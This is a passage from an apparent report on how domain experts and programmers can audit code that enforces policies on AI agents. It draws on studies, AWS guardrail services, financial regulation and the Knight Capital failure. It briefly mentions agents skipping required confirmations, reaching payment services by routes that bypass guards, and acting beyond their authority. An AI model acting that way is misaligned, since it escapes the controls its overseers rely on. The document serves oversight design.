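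This makes it risky to let software discard rules because they block too often. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that checks an agent's actions partly by having a model answer yes-or-no questions compiled from the policy. If the model confidently reports a violation on more than 10% of the recorded calls to a tool, the software drops the question. It dropped 17 of 86 questions for the airline. This is a sensible way to try to remove questions that the model can't answer well from the available evidence, but the recordings don't label which calls were right and which were wrong. If an agent skips the confirmation in a third of its calls, the software would drop a good question about confirmation. A domain expert should at least see the list of dropped questions, with a few of the calls that caused each one to be dropped.

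Recordings also cover only situations that have already happened. Yu and colleagues could not assess the confirmation rule for compensation certificates because no successful conversation included one. A company's logs will contain few attacks, few cases from a product it launched last week, and perhaps no refunds from the holiday season. Real logs may be more varied than the benchmark's recordings, which use simulated customers, but they will have no scorer to mark which conversations succeeded.

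Finally, a recording continues unchanged after a block, whereas a real agent would ask the customer for confirmation or try another tool. Replay therefore shows which calls a rule would block, but not how much a block would inconvenience customers. In live tests on the airline tasks, the agent completed more tasks with the rules than without them, despite the high share of blocked calls.

### Counterexamples to a stated requirement

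The expert can state a requirement that must hold in every case and have a program look for exceptions, instead of judging cases one by one. For example, the requirement might be that no refund above $500 goes out without a manager's approval. A programmer writes the requirement and the rules, both in a formal notation. The program, called a solver, then checks every combination of facts that the rules can distinguish. It either proves that the requirement always holds or returns a counterexample.

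With the two refund rules described earlier, one of which allows large refunds in urgent cases while the other lets the agent mark any case urgent on request, the counterexample might read:

1. The customer asks the agent to treat her case as urgent.
2. The agent marks the case urgent.
3. The agent pays a refund of $700. No manager has approved it.

An expert can judge this story easily. If the policy forbids the payment, the rules are wrong. If the company wants urgent refunds to skip approval, the requirement was too strict, and the expert corrects it and runs the search again.

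Counterexamples are particularly good at exposing false allows. If the search finishes, the solver finds a fault that affects one case in a million as surely as one that affects half of them. It also searches for plans that break the constraints, which people did badly in the capture-the-flag experiments, where they tended to look for plans that worked instead.

These checks can miss errors in the requirement and in the facts the rules rely on. When McCall and colleagues asked people to complete requirements for household rules, success rates ranged from zero to 98% depending on the sentence and the goal. A solver that treats `customer_confirmed` as a yes or no value can't detect that the code sets it to "yes" for the wrong booking.

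AutoTap (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) writes or repairs household rules so that they satisfy requirements a user has stated. In a user study, novices made significantly fewer mistakes when they expressed what they wanted through AutoTap than when they wrote trigger-action rules themselves. This supports letting non-programmers state requirements. It is weaker evidence that they can audit rules, because the participants were expressing their own wishes and were not asked to find faults in someone else's rules.

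### Cases whose verdict changes

Policies change, and a model may write different code each time it generates the rules. Comparing two versions line by line is a poor way to find changes in behavior, because a completely rewritten rule may behave as before, while one new word may reverse every verdict. A program can instead run both versions on the same scenarios and recordings and keep only the cases where their verdicts differ. The expert then marks each change as intended or not.

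An example from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows how little the expert has to read. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a bank's rule that blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The policy doesn't specify whether blocked transfers count towards the total. The generated rule counts every attempt, and another version could count only completed transfers. Suppose a customer tries to make three transfers in one afternoon (an illustration):

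| Transfer | Total attempted | Total if completed | Version that counts attempts | Version that counts completed transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | Allow | Allow |
| $25,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 | Block | Block |
| $15,000 | $70,000 | $45,000 | Block | Allow |

The generated rule for this is about ten lines of nested conditions. The expert only needs to read the last row of the table and decide whether this customer should be able to move the $15,000. Research on asking people about cases that distinguish one candidate formula from another uses the same idea, but it has not yet been tested with human users.

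Some evidence from human participants supports this procedure. Zhao and colleagues (2021) compared ways of showing how two sets of household rules differ. At least in complicated situations, people were better at choosing the set that met a given goal when they saw differences in behaviour than when they saw only differences in the rules' text.

A company can also make the comparison on live traffic. AWS's agent policy service lets customers mark a rule as active or log-only. The service evaluates both kinds on every request, but only active rules determine the verdict, and it records the results of log-only rules separately. New rules are active by default, so an auditor should check that a rule described as "on trial" is set to log-only.

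A list of changes is short and easy to review, but it can't reveal a fault that both versions share, so the procedure suits later audits better than the first.

### Reporting a mistake and choosing the repair

The expert may have more to do after finding a wrong verdict, because somebody still has to change the rule and confirm that the change is right. In their simulated-home study, Zhang and colleagues tested how well people do this with and without help. Each of the 30 participants worked on five sets of nearly correct rules.

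Ten participants edited the rules by hand. Another ten marked on a timeline when a device had done something it shouldn't have or failed to do something it should have. Software then searched for rule changes that would have prevented these mistakes, and the participants chose from a ranked list of those changes. For the last ten, the software inferred the mistakes from what the participants did, such as closing a shade just after it had opened automatically.

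| How participants corrected the rules | Average time per task | Tasks with significantly better results than by hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4 min 54 s | |
| By marking the wrong moments | 10 min 57 s | 3 of 5 |
| With moments inferred by the software | 5 min 57 s | 1 of 5 |

Participants who edited rules by hand usually failed to get them completely right. On four of the five tasks, at most two of the ten participants produced a completely correct solution. Half did on the easiest task, which only required changing the time a light came on. In 21 of these 50 sessions, participants showed that they had misunderstood the parts of a rule, for instance by treating an event as a lasting state, and none of those sessions ended with a completely correct solution.

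Marking the mistakes helped most when nobody noticed the problem at first, such as when an entrance gate stayed open all night. The software that relied on people's reactions never found the right correction for the gate, because by morning there was nothing left to react to. A company that waits for customers to complain has the same problem with false allows. An expert who reviews a record of past actions can mark a forbidden refund even if the customer was happy with it.

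However, people often failed to recognise the right correction. In the task about a blind that opened when it was dark outside, the software could produce the right change, but only 50% to 60% of the participants who had this help chose it. In 10 of the 100 sessions with either tool, participants rejected every correct change they were offered. One participant thought that a condition that would have kept the blind closed would make it open more often, so she rejected it. Participants also misread rules much more often when the software had written them, for example by confusing "above" with "below".

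The tools could show how each change would have affected past verdicts, which should have prevented some of these mistakes. Participants looked at these effects in only 9 of the 100 sessions, although the researchers had explained the feature beforehand. A company that wants its experts to judge a repair by its effects should show them the changed verdicts by default and the text of the rule on request.

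The results concern repairing rules rather than finding faults, but they support dividing the work so that the expert marks wrong outcomes and someone or something else proposes the correction.

### What current products ask of the reviewer

Two Amazon services now turn written policies into formal logic for a person to check. One of them, Automated Reasoning checks, tests a chatbot's statements about a policy. It doesn't block tool calls, but its test screen comes closest to the scenario procedure.

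AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes a service that generates scenarios from the rules and shows them to a reviewer, starting with the ones most likely to be wrong. In its example, employees need 12 months of full-time work to qualify for parental leave, but a scenario shows somebody who qualifies after three. The reviewer gives it a thumbs down and explains why in ordinary language. The service then proposes changes to the rules, which the reviewer can accept. A thumbs up saves the scenario as a test for later versions.

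A separate kind of test checks how the service translates ordinary language. The reviewer enters a question and an answer, and says whether the answer is valid. For example, an employee with two years' service might ask whether she can take leave, and the answer might be yes. The test can reveal that the service has translated "2 years" as two months. But even a result of "valid" covers only the parts of the answer that the service translated.

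The procedure suits the domain expert, but the cases come from the rules under review. If the translation left out adoptive parents, the rules have no variable for adoption, so no generated scenario can mention it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) explains that the service can also write questions and answers from the same document it used for the rules. A reviewer should add cases from other sources, such as past disputes.

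AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced in June that the system can now work out which rule changes would make the customer's tests pass. This saves effort, but once the system has adjusted the rules to fit the tests, passing them is no longer independent evidence that the rules are right. The expert should hold back some scenarios and run them only at the end.

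The other service does control agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) gives 3 March 2026 as the service's general release date and lists compliance teams among those who can define rules. The user describes a rule in English, and the service translates it into Cedar, the access language with `permit` and `forbid` rules. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an automatic analysis then looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. By default, AWS won't create a rule if the analysis finds a problem, and it recommends a log-only trial before a rule takes effect.

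InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the service has also supported Dogwood, a language whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions. The authoring tool returns each rule next to the sentence it came from and lists the sentences it could not translate. For example, it cannot translate a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, because Dogwood has no calendar, or a daily limit across several conversations, because the service checks one conversation at a time. A compliance officer can use this list to decide which requirements need a different control.

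In the same article, AWS acknowledges that its validation shows only that a rule is well formed and refers to real tools. Whether the rule expresses what the author meant is a judgement that "stays with the person who owns the document". AWS suggests reading the sentence and the Dogwood rule side by side. For the transfer limit, that means following ten lines of nested conditions, which few compliance officers could do. It would be fairer to ask them about the scenarios in the transfer table.

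### When experts disagree about the right verdict

All of these procedures assume that somebody knows the right verdict. Yu and colleagues' check of their own measurements suggests that the right verdict may often be in doubt. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a second opinion on 160 of the agent's changes to records, about a third of which broke their hand-written rules. The model's verdicts matched those from the rules for only half of the changes, which was no better than chance.

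The researchers then examined the 77 disagreements that remained when the model saw only the clauses covered by the rules:

| Reason for the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The policy allows more than one interpretation | 43 |
| The model got the facts wrong | 30 |
| The hand-written rules were wrong | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

Some of the factual mistakes were simple, such as when the model decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for the 24-hour cancellation window. Experienced staff would probably make fewer such mistakes, but two people could easily disagree on the questions of interpretation. In 24 of the 43 cases, the question was whether a customer who says "yes" to several announced changes has confirmed all of them or only the first. If one "yes" covers them all, the share of the unguarded airline agent's changes that broke the rules falls from 66.3% to 36.8%.

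An expert who judges cases alone may settle such a question without noticing it. If two experts judge the same cases separately, their disagreements would reveal the question, and the policy owner can then answer it. The answer belongs in the policy, because a model that regenerates the rules from the old wording may follow the other interpretation. AWS's advice on wording covers several similar questions, such as whether a limit counts attempts or completed actions, how far back the count goes, and whether "three transfers per hour" means three by one caller or three from one account.

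## Dividing the work between domain experts and programmers

A policy owner can decide what "three transfers per hour" means but may need a programmer to find the database field that counts the transfers. The programmer has no authority to settle the meaning. The two do seem to need each other, but research on statutes suggests that a lawyer and a programmer who simply share a task still produce wrong code. A company that has both review the rules therefore has to plan who checks what.

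### Lawyers and programmers at one screen

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for tax and benefits law. A Catala file places the matching code next to each passage of the law. Laws tend to state a general rule and add the exceptions later. For example, US tax law lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. In many programming languages, the special case has to come first. Catala lets a later paragraph override an earlier one, so the code can keep the order of the law and a lawyer can follow both together.

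Lawyers helped choose the language's keywords, but Merigoux and colleagues don't expect them to write code. Instead, a programmer writes the code while a lawyer watches and reviews it. In four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers, the team encoded about 15% of the section on home sales, including its most-used exceptions.

Domain experts and programmers usually work separately. In French government agencies, lawyers write a detailed specification and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. Staff at one agency told researchers that the specification was often ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but tight budgets limited their number and quality.

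Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers could read the code, which may be the closest anyone has come to testing certification by non-programmers. They showed Catala code for the home-sales rule to 18 law graduate students in Paris, none of whom had programmed before. The code contained a deliberate error, a "less than or equal" sign changed to "greater than or equal". The students read the code for 10 minutes and then had 15 minutes to question the people who wrote it. Afterwards, seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of those seven had spotted the error.

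The researchers call this "very encouraging" after a two-hour crash course. It is less encouraging for an audit, because five people were ready to certify faulty code. A compliance officer reading familiar policy might do better, since the students were French and didn't know American tax law. But the students also had the law beside the code and the language's designers on the call.

A clause-by-clause reading can catch errors that tests miss, as another of the group's projects shows. They encoded France's family benefits, ran some test cases, and found no difference from the official online simulator. But when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it ignored an exemption from the income cap for families with one child in overseas territories. A test case about such a family would have exposed the error. Writing at least one case for every exception in the policy helps avoid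 such gaps.

### How differently people encode the same law

Even people with the same training encode a law differently. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding legislation*, had three legally trained research assistants separately translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act into a formal language. In the first week, pairs of assistants shared on average only 4% of the terms they defined, and none of their rules matched.

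Before the second week's work, the three met for two hours to agree on key terms. They then encoded different sections of the Act separately. The overlap in terms rose to 58%, but only 1% of the rules matched. After the researchers tidied up names and formatting, these figures rose to 85% and 39%.

These percentages measure similarity, not correctness. Two people can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, and both versions will give the same results. Other differences could change the meaning. One participant treated "research or study" as a single condition, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The text also listed matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider, and one participant did not encode these as obligations.

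Harmless differences like the first are another reason to compare two sets of rules by their verdicts. The two-hour meeting is worth copying, although the experiment was tiny and used different sections each week. An expert and a programmer could agree on what "confirmed" or "original payment method" means before either looks at a rule.

### What programmers got wrong

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding a legal expert prevents errors. Fifteen teams each wrote a small program to advise people on which debts they would still owe after bankruptcy. Nine teams consisted of one or two programmers, and six paired a programmer with a law student. The programmers were students or recent graduates with some industry experience.

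The passage of law the teams worked from covers three kinds of debt: debts from fraud, family support payments such as child support, and student loans. Bankruptcy doesn't normally cancel any of them, but it can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". A program therefore has to consider each debt separately, and only two of the 15 programs did this correctly, one from a programmer-only team and one from a mixed team.

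Many of the programmers thought the task was easy. They spent a median of seven minutes researching the law, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. Several teams concluded that people could escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. One programmer remarked that this "doesn't seem right", but the team followed its reading of the text. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy.

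They also had trouble with "undue hardship". Three of the programmer-only teams found a court-developed test for it online, but none used it. Six of the nine programs asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception. As in Colorado's benefits system, the programmers' mistakes came largely from not knowing the policy.

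### Why a legal expert was not enough

The law students understood the law better, but five of the six mixed teams still produced programs that gave wrong or incomplete advice. Much of what the students knew never reached the programmer. Most wrote an outline or drew a flowchart, which the programmer treated as the specification. One flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud, so someone who also had a student loan would get no advice about the loan. When another law student noticed that the program skipped a question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the written questions, and the team left the program as it was.

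Some law students also changed a common legal test to make it easier to code. Under this test, courts consider whether borrowers could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying their loans. Many of the students replaced that standard with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. A domain expert should therefore settle what a clause means before discussing how to program it. If the code can't express that meaning, the company can send the cases the clause covers to a person instead of quietly making the policy stricter.

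The law students left the testing to the programmers, which is the failure most relevant to an audit. In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In one exchange, a programmer found an error, tried slightly different inputs, saw no error and said the program worked. The law student accepted this, and they submitted the program unchanged.

In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked what each program file did and eventually wrote instructions in an if-then form close to code. The programmer asked about the law, and the two kept checking each other's understanding. This is an attractive model, but it comes from only one team. A team of two programmers also succeeded, after one challenged the other's reading and looked up the law.

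The experiment had too few teams to show whether mixed teams do better. The participants were also inexperienced, had at most five hours, and were building programs rather than auditing them. Still, Escher and colleagues found the faulty structures partly by running each program on made-up people with several kinds of debt. The law students could have written those test cases without reading any code.

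### What people still had to supply for a language model

Language models now write much of the code that programmers used to write, but people still have to prepare the material and check the result. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a Georgetown University report from March 2025, describes experiments with food stamp and Medicaid rules. The researchers used GPT-4o, which current models far outperform, so the report's account of the work people had to do is more informative than the model's scores.

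In one experiment, the model had to fill in each state's eligibility rules, such as its income limits. It gave unreliable results until the researchers wrote a template listing the rules to look for. Even with the template, it got every income and asset limit wrong when it had no policy documents, but it got nearly everything right once it had them. One remaining error was how long Georgia approves people for benefits. The relevant passage was missing from the documents, and the model didn't report the gap. Someone who knows the policy could notice a missing document before anyone generates code.

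In another experiment, researchers asked a model for a program to decide whether food stamp applicants in Georgia had to register for work. They picked out the relevant policy text and checked by hand that it was complete. A short prompt produced a program with wrong results, and a detailed one produced a partly correct program. When they had the model summarise the policy and outline the logic before writing the code, the program didn't run.

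The researchers often couldn't tell whether an error came from misreading the policy or from faulty programming. They also list their lack of test cases written by policy experts as a limitation. Better models reduce the number of errors, but a company still needs such test cases to find the remaining errors.

### What legal experts did with a policy format

IBM's researchers have tested a format meant for lawyers and programmers to share. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes policies for what an AI system may say. Each policy names a risk and lists, in plain English, what a reply may and cannot contain. An entry on underage drinking, for example, rules out "Ways to circumvent age verification". Other fields are for the software, such as a version number, a type of reply and a code that reports a violation.

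Six people, including legal experts, cybersecurity specialists and AI scientists, reviewed 102 draft policies that the researchers knew were imperfect. Five discussed and edited the drafts, and the sixth, who had real authority in the organisation, decided which to approve. They ended up with 80 policies after merging duplicates, regrouping risks and dropping some entries. The approver rejected some policies because the risk didn't seem to need a control, and a programmer shouldn't make that decision.

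Three other legal experts then wrote a policy from scratch. They understood the format easily but copied the files into Word to edit them and track changes. The lawyers in the earlier review had also preferred meetings and chat messages to the programmers' version-control system. A company can easily let experts work in Word and have someone transfer the approved text.

Neither group paid much attention to the software fields, and the legal experts who wrote the new policy left them empty. Baracaldo and colleagues say developers can easily add them later. This is true of a version number, but the type of reply can change what the policy does. One option refuses the request, another passes it to a person, and a third responds normally and only logs the event. A developer who chose the third could allow requests that the expert meant to ban. The expert should make this choice by answering a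 plain question, such as "What should happen if someone asks for this?"

The evaluation supports asking experts to review requirements in plain English, but it is not evidence that they can audit code. The participants reviewed statements about a chatbot's replies, with no conditions to trace, data fields to look up or order of checks to follow. The researchers also didn't plant errors or count how many the participants missed.

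### A division of work, clause by clause

The table shows a proposed division of work for enforcement code, meant to avoid these failures. It is based on the evidence above, but no experiment has tested the whole procedure.

| Question for each clause | Who answers | Who checks | What remains on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it require, and what are the exceptions? | Domain expert | Policy owner, if the wording is ambiguous | The agreed meaning and any reading they rejected |
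| Which tools does it affect, and where do the facts come from? | Programmer | Domain expert, who looks for missing business processes | The tools, the data fields and what happens if a value is missing |
| What is the right verdict in particular cases? | Domain expert, before seeing the code's verdicts | Another domain expert, for a sample | The cases, the expected verdicts and the date |
| Does every part of the clause have a rule? | Another domain expert, starting from the policy | Programmer, starting from the rules | The matching rules and the reason for any deliberate gap |
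| Does the code give the expected verdicts? | Software | Domain expert and programmer together | Each mismatch and how they settled it |

Suppose a shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The expert decides that a gift card belonging to someone else doesn't count. She also notices that the clause doesn't cover an order paid for with two cards, so she asks the policy owner, who says the shop should refund each card the amount charged to it.

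The programmer finds that the tools for cancelling and returning orders both pay refunds, and identifies the fields that record how the customer paid. The expert points out that customers also get money back when they exchange an item for a cheaper one. The programmer then finds that the exchange tool has its own payment argument, which no rule covers. Neither had enough information to find this gap alone.

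The expert then writes her cases, including refunds to the original card, a different card, the customer's own gift card and a gift card belonging to the customer's sister. The programmer adds cases that the expert wouldn't think of, such as an order with no payment method on record, but the expert decides the verdicts. If the code allows a refund to the sister's gift card, they look for the cause together. When Catala's software runs a test case, it can list the passages of law behind each step of the result. A similar log for enforcement code would let the expert see which clause the code applied.

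People find it hard to notice what they left out, so another expert should check for omissions, working from the original policy and not the first expert's notes. Datla and colleagues used a stricter version of this check when they prepared their reference rules. Two people read each passage independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. A company could reserve the stricter version for clauses that involve large payments or personal data. As with the groups that inspected spreadsheets, the benefit comes mostly from people working separately before they compare results.

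The record should let a later reviewer go from a rule to its source clause and back. In the system by Datla and colleagues, each rule carries the name of its source document, a citation and an identifier for the exact passage. In *Explainability by design* (2025), Cristani, Governatori and colleagues argue that the process of turning legal text into rules implicitly contains an explanation of those rules. If so, a company that discards its notes from this process will have to reconstruct the explanation later.

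The work can also improve the policy. According to a report published by Jersey's parliament (States Assembly, 2026), computer-readable drafts of laws can help drafters find errors and help policy officers check that a draft does what they want. The question about the two cards is a small example, since the shop would have had to answer it eventually.

### What this might cost

The estimate below is for a policy of 50 clauses, slightly more than the 43 requirements in the airline policy. The times are illustrative assumptions, not measurements, and cover only the work that remains after a model has written the code.

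| Task for one clause | Domain expert | Programmer | Other expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the meaning | 15 min | 15 min | |
| Trace the tools and data | 5 min | 20 min | |
| Write eight cases with verdicts | 25 min | | |
| Enter and run the cases | | 20 min | |
| Settle mismatches | 10 min | 10 min | |
| Check for omissions and judge a sample of cases | | | 12 min |
| **Total** | **55 min** | **65 min** | **12 min** |

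This makes 132 minutes per clause, or 110 hours for 50 clauses. A two-hour meeting of all three people to agree on terms brings the total to 116 hours, about three weeks' work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, the audit would cost $11,600.

Dense legal text would take longer. The Catala group spent eight hours on 15% of one section of tax law. At that pace, the whole section would take about 53 hours of meetings between at least two people, although the researchers expected the rest to be easier. They were also writing the code themselves. A company's refund rules are usually simpler than tax law, but a few badly written clauses could still take up much of the time.

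Later audits should take much less time. If the company changes five clauses, reviewing them takes about 11 hours at the same rates, and the software can rerun the other 360 cases to check whether the changes broke anything else. A company that doesn't have time for the full procedure could write fewer cases for clauses where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. The omission check is worth keeping because it takes only 10 of the 116 hours and looks for the errors that the other steps are most likely to miss.

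### Whether the expert merely trusts the programmer

The expert still can't read the code, so a joint review may amount to the programmer saying "it works" and the expert agreeing, as happened in the bankruptcy experiment. The programmers there were also overconfident. Fifteen of the 19 were willing to let court clerks use their programs to decide real cases, while none of the six law students were.

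The expert can reduce this problem by independently writing down the verdicts she expects. If she has written that the policy forbids a refund to the sister's gift card, and the code allows it, the programmer's assurance doesn't remove the mismatch. This works only if she writes down the verdict before seeing the result and keeps a copy that the programmer can't change.

The programmer can still influence the outcome in less obvious ways, such as by entering the facts wrongly. If the programmer records the sister's card as the customer's own, the code will allow the refund and wrongly appear faulty. The opposite mistake could hide a real fault. The software should therefore use fixed rules to turn the entered facts back into plain English, so the expert can compare them with what she wrote.

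The programmer may also persuade the expert that her verdict was wrong. Sometimes it was, so she needs to be able to change it, but the record should show the original verdict and the reason for the change. If the 400 cases produce 40 mismatches and the expert changes her verdict in 35 of them, the policy may be unclear, or she may be deferring to the programmer too easily. Another expert could judge those 35 cases without seeing the code's verdicts or the first expert's changes.

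The expert still can't tell from test cases, however many there are, whether the live system reads the same data fields as the test system, or whether the agent can reach the payment service by a route that bypasses the guard. The company needs a programmer who didn't build the system to check both.

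## What an accountable manager can sign

At the end of an audit, the accountable manager must decide whether to put the agent into service, relying on what the expert and the programmer found. Financial firms have faced this problem with share-trading software for more than a decade, so their rules and failures are a useful guide.

### What the law requires

The broad rules on human oversight in the EU's AI Act cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it, while staying aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, a company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training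 and authority, but neither article requires them to read code.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit. The trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. These rules would probably cover an agent that screens loan applicants but not one that rebooks flights.

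Investment firms that trade by algorithm already have more specific duties under the chapter *General organisational requirements* of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589. Their compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate and stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical details. They must also be able to cancel all the firm's outstanding orders at once, or to reach someone who can. A person chosen by senior management authorises each new algorithm or substantial update. For every material change to the software, the firm records what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it.

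Under the regulation, compliance officers therefore need to know what the software does and whom to ask, but not how to program. The regulation doesn't define "general understanding". For enforcement code, a sensible minimum might be the ability to explain which facts each guard uses, where those facts come from and what happens when one is missing.

In the United States, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires a personal signature from the chief executive of any broker with direct access to a stock exchange. These brokers must have controls that reject orders above set credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The controls do much the same job as code that enforces rules on AI agents. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them.

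Some brokers wanted a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, refused. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) explains that the risks called for the most senior management, and that the duty should bring business and compliance staff together. It also says a broker can't simply accept a software developer's assurance that the controls work, even if the developer is a stock exchange. A company that buys its guards from a vendor could sensibly apply the same principle.

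Financial regulators have started to address AI agents too. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to Mayer Brown's (2025) summary, firms that use agents should consider monitoring what the agents can access, defining when a human must be involved, logging actions and setting guardrails. The risks FINRA names include agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. Mayer Brown's list of considerations does not cover how a firm should check that a guardrail follows its policy.

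The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, goes a little further on trading algorithms that use AI. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) concludes from the duty of general understanding that these algorithms should be explainable. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This could easily happen to an agent's rules if a model regenerates them every few weeks.

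### What Knight Capital's certificate missed

In March 2012, the chief executive of Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, signed the yearly certificate. On 1 August, Knight's software made trades for 45 minutes that no customer wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes both the software and the certificate in detail.

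Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg worked roughly like this (an illustration):

```python
while shares_traded < shares_ordered:
    send_small_order()
```

The loop should end once the customer's order is complete. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, `shares_traded` would stay at zero and the loop would never end, but nobody noticed because nobody was using the function.

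In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the new code, and no second person checked. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

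Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran Power Peg as well.

Several of Knight's systems checked orders before they reached SMARS, but none compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The main monitoring screen showed the growing positions but not their limits, so anyone watching had to know the limits already.

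Knight's compliance department had led a review of these controls with business and technology staff. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A review that starts from existing controls can't find a missing one. If they had started from the rule, which requires brokers to block orders that appear to be duplicates, they might have asked what would stop SMARS from sending the same order twice.

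Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

The certificate itself was defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar error, and all believed that Knight complied.

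Better wording would not have stopped any of the orders on 1 August. The eight supporting signatures added little, because they accompanied a report on the same inadequate reviews. But the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the new code's installation could have prevented the losses. A manager who can't program could have asked who had confirmed that all eight servers were running the approved version.

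Knight's failure alone can't show how often certified controls fail, and the SEC investigated it because it was so costly. Knight's employees also wrote the faulty code without a language model. But an agent's guards can fail in the same ways, through a missing check, a limit that blocks nothing or an old version that is still running. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA says it expects firms to check the combined size of the smaller orders against the original order they were split from, partly to catch endless loops like Knight's.

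### Whether a human signature improves decisions

Many laws rely on human checks to make automated decisions safer. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such checks. He concluded from research on how people work with algorithms that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because they make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to low-level staff.

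Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, which is narrower than an audit. His evidence therefore applies more directly to an employee who approves each refund than to one who audits the refund rules beforehand. But his warning about false security applies to both, because a signed audit can also make people stop asking questions.

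More recent work supports his doubts. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises research showing that people can rely too heavily on an algorithm even when they have formal authority over the decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving decisions one by one becomes rubber-stamping when there are too many of them. It describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants judged defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer-generated risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

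Experiments on blame have had more mixed results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined approving loans with an AI system or a human colleague. When the outcome was bad, those paired with the AI held themselves more responsible than those paired with a human did. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people blame a computer system less than a person or a company for the same decision. But in one of its own experiments, one party only asked for money and the other decided to hack banks to get it. Participants blamed the hacker more, whether it was a human or an AI.

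These were opinions about imagined events, and a court or regulator may judge differently. The opinions suggest that a manager who signs for an agent may take on much of the blame, though not necessarily all of it. They are not evidence that signing makes the agent safer.

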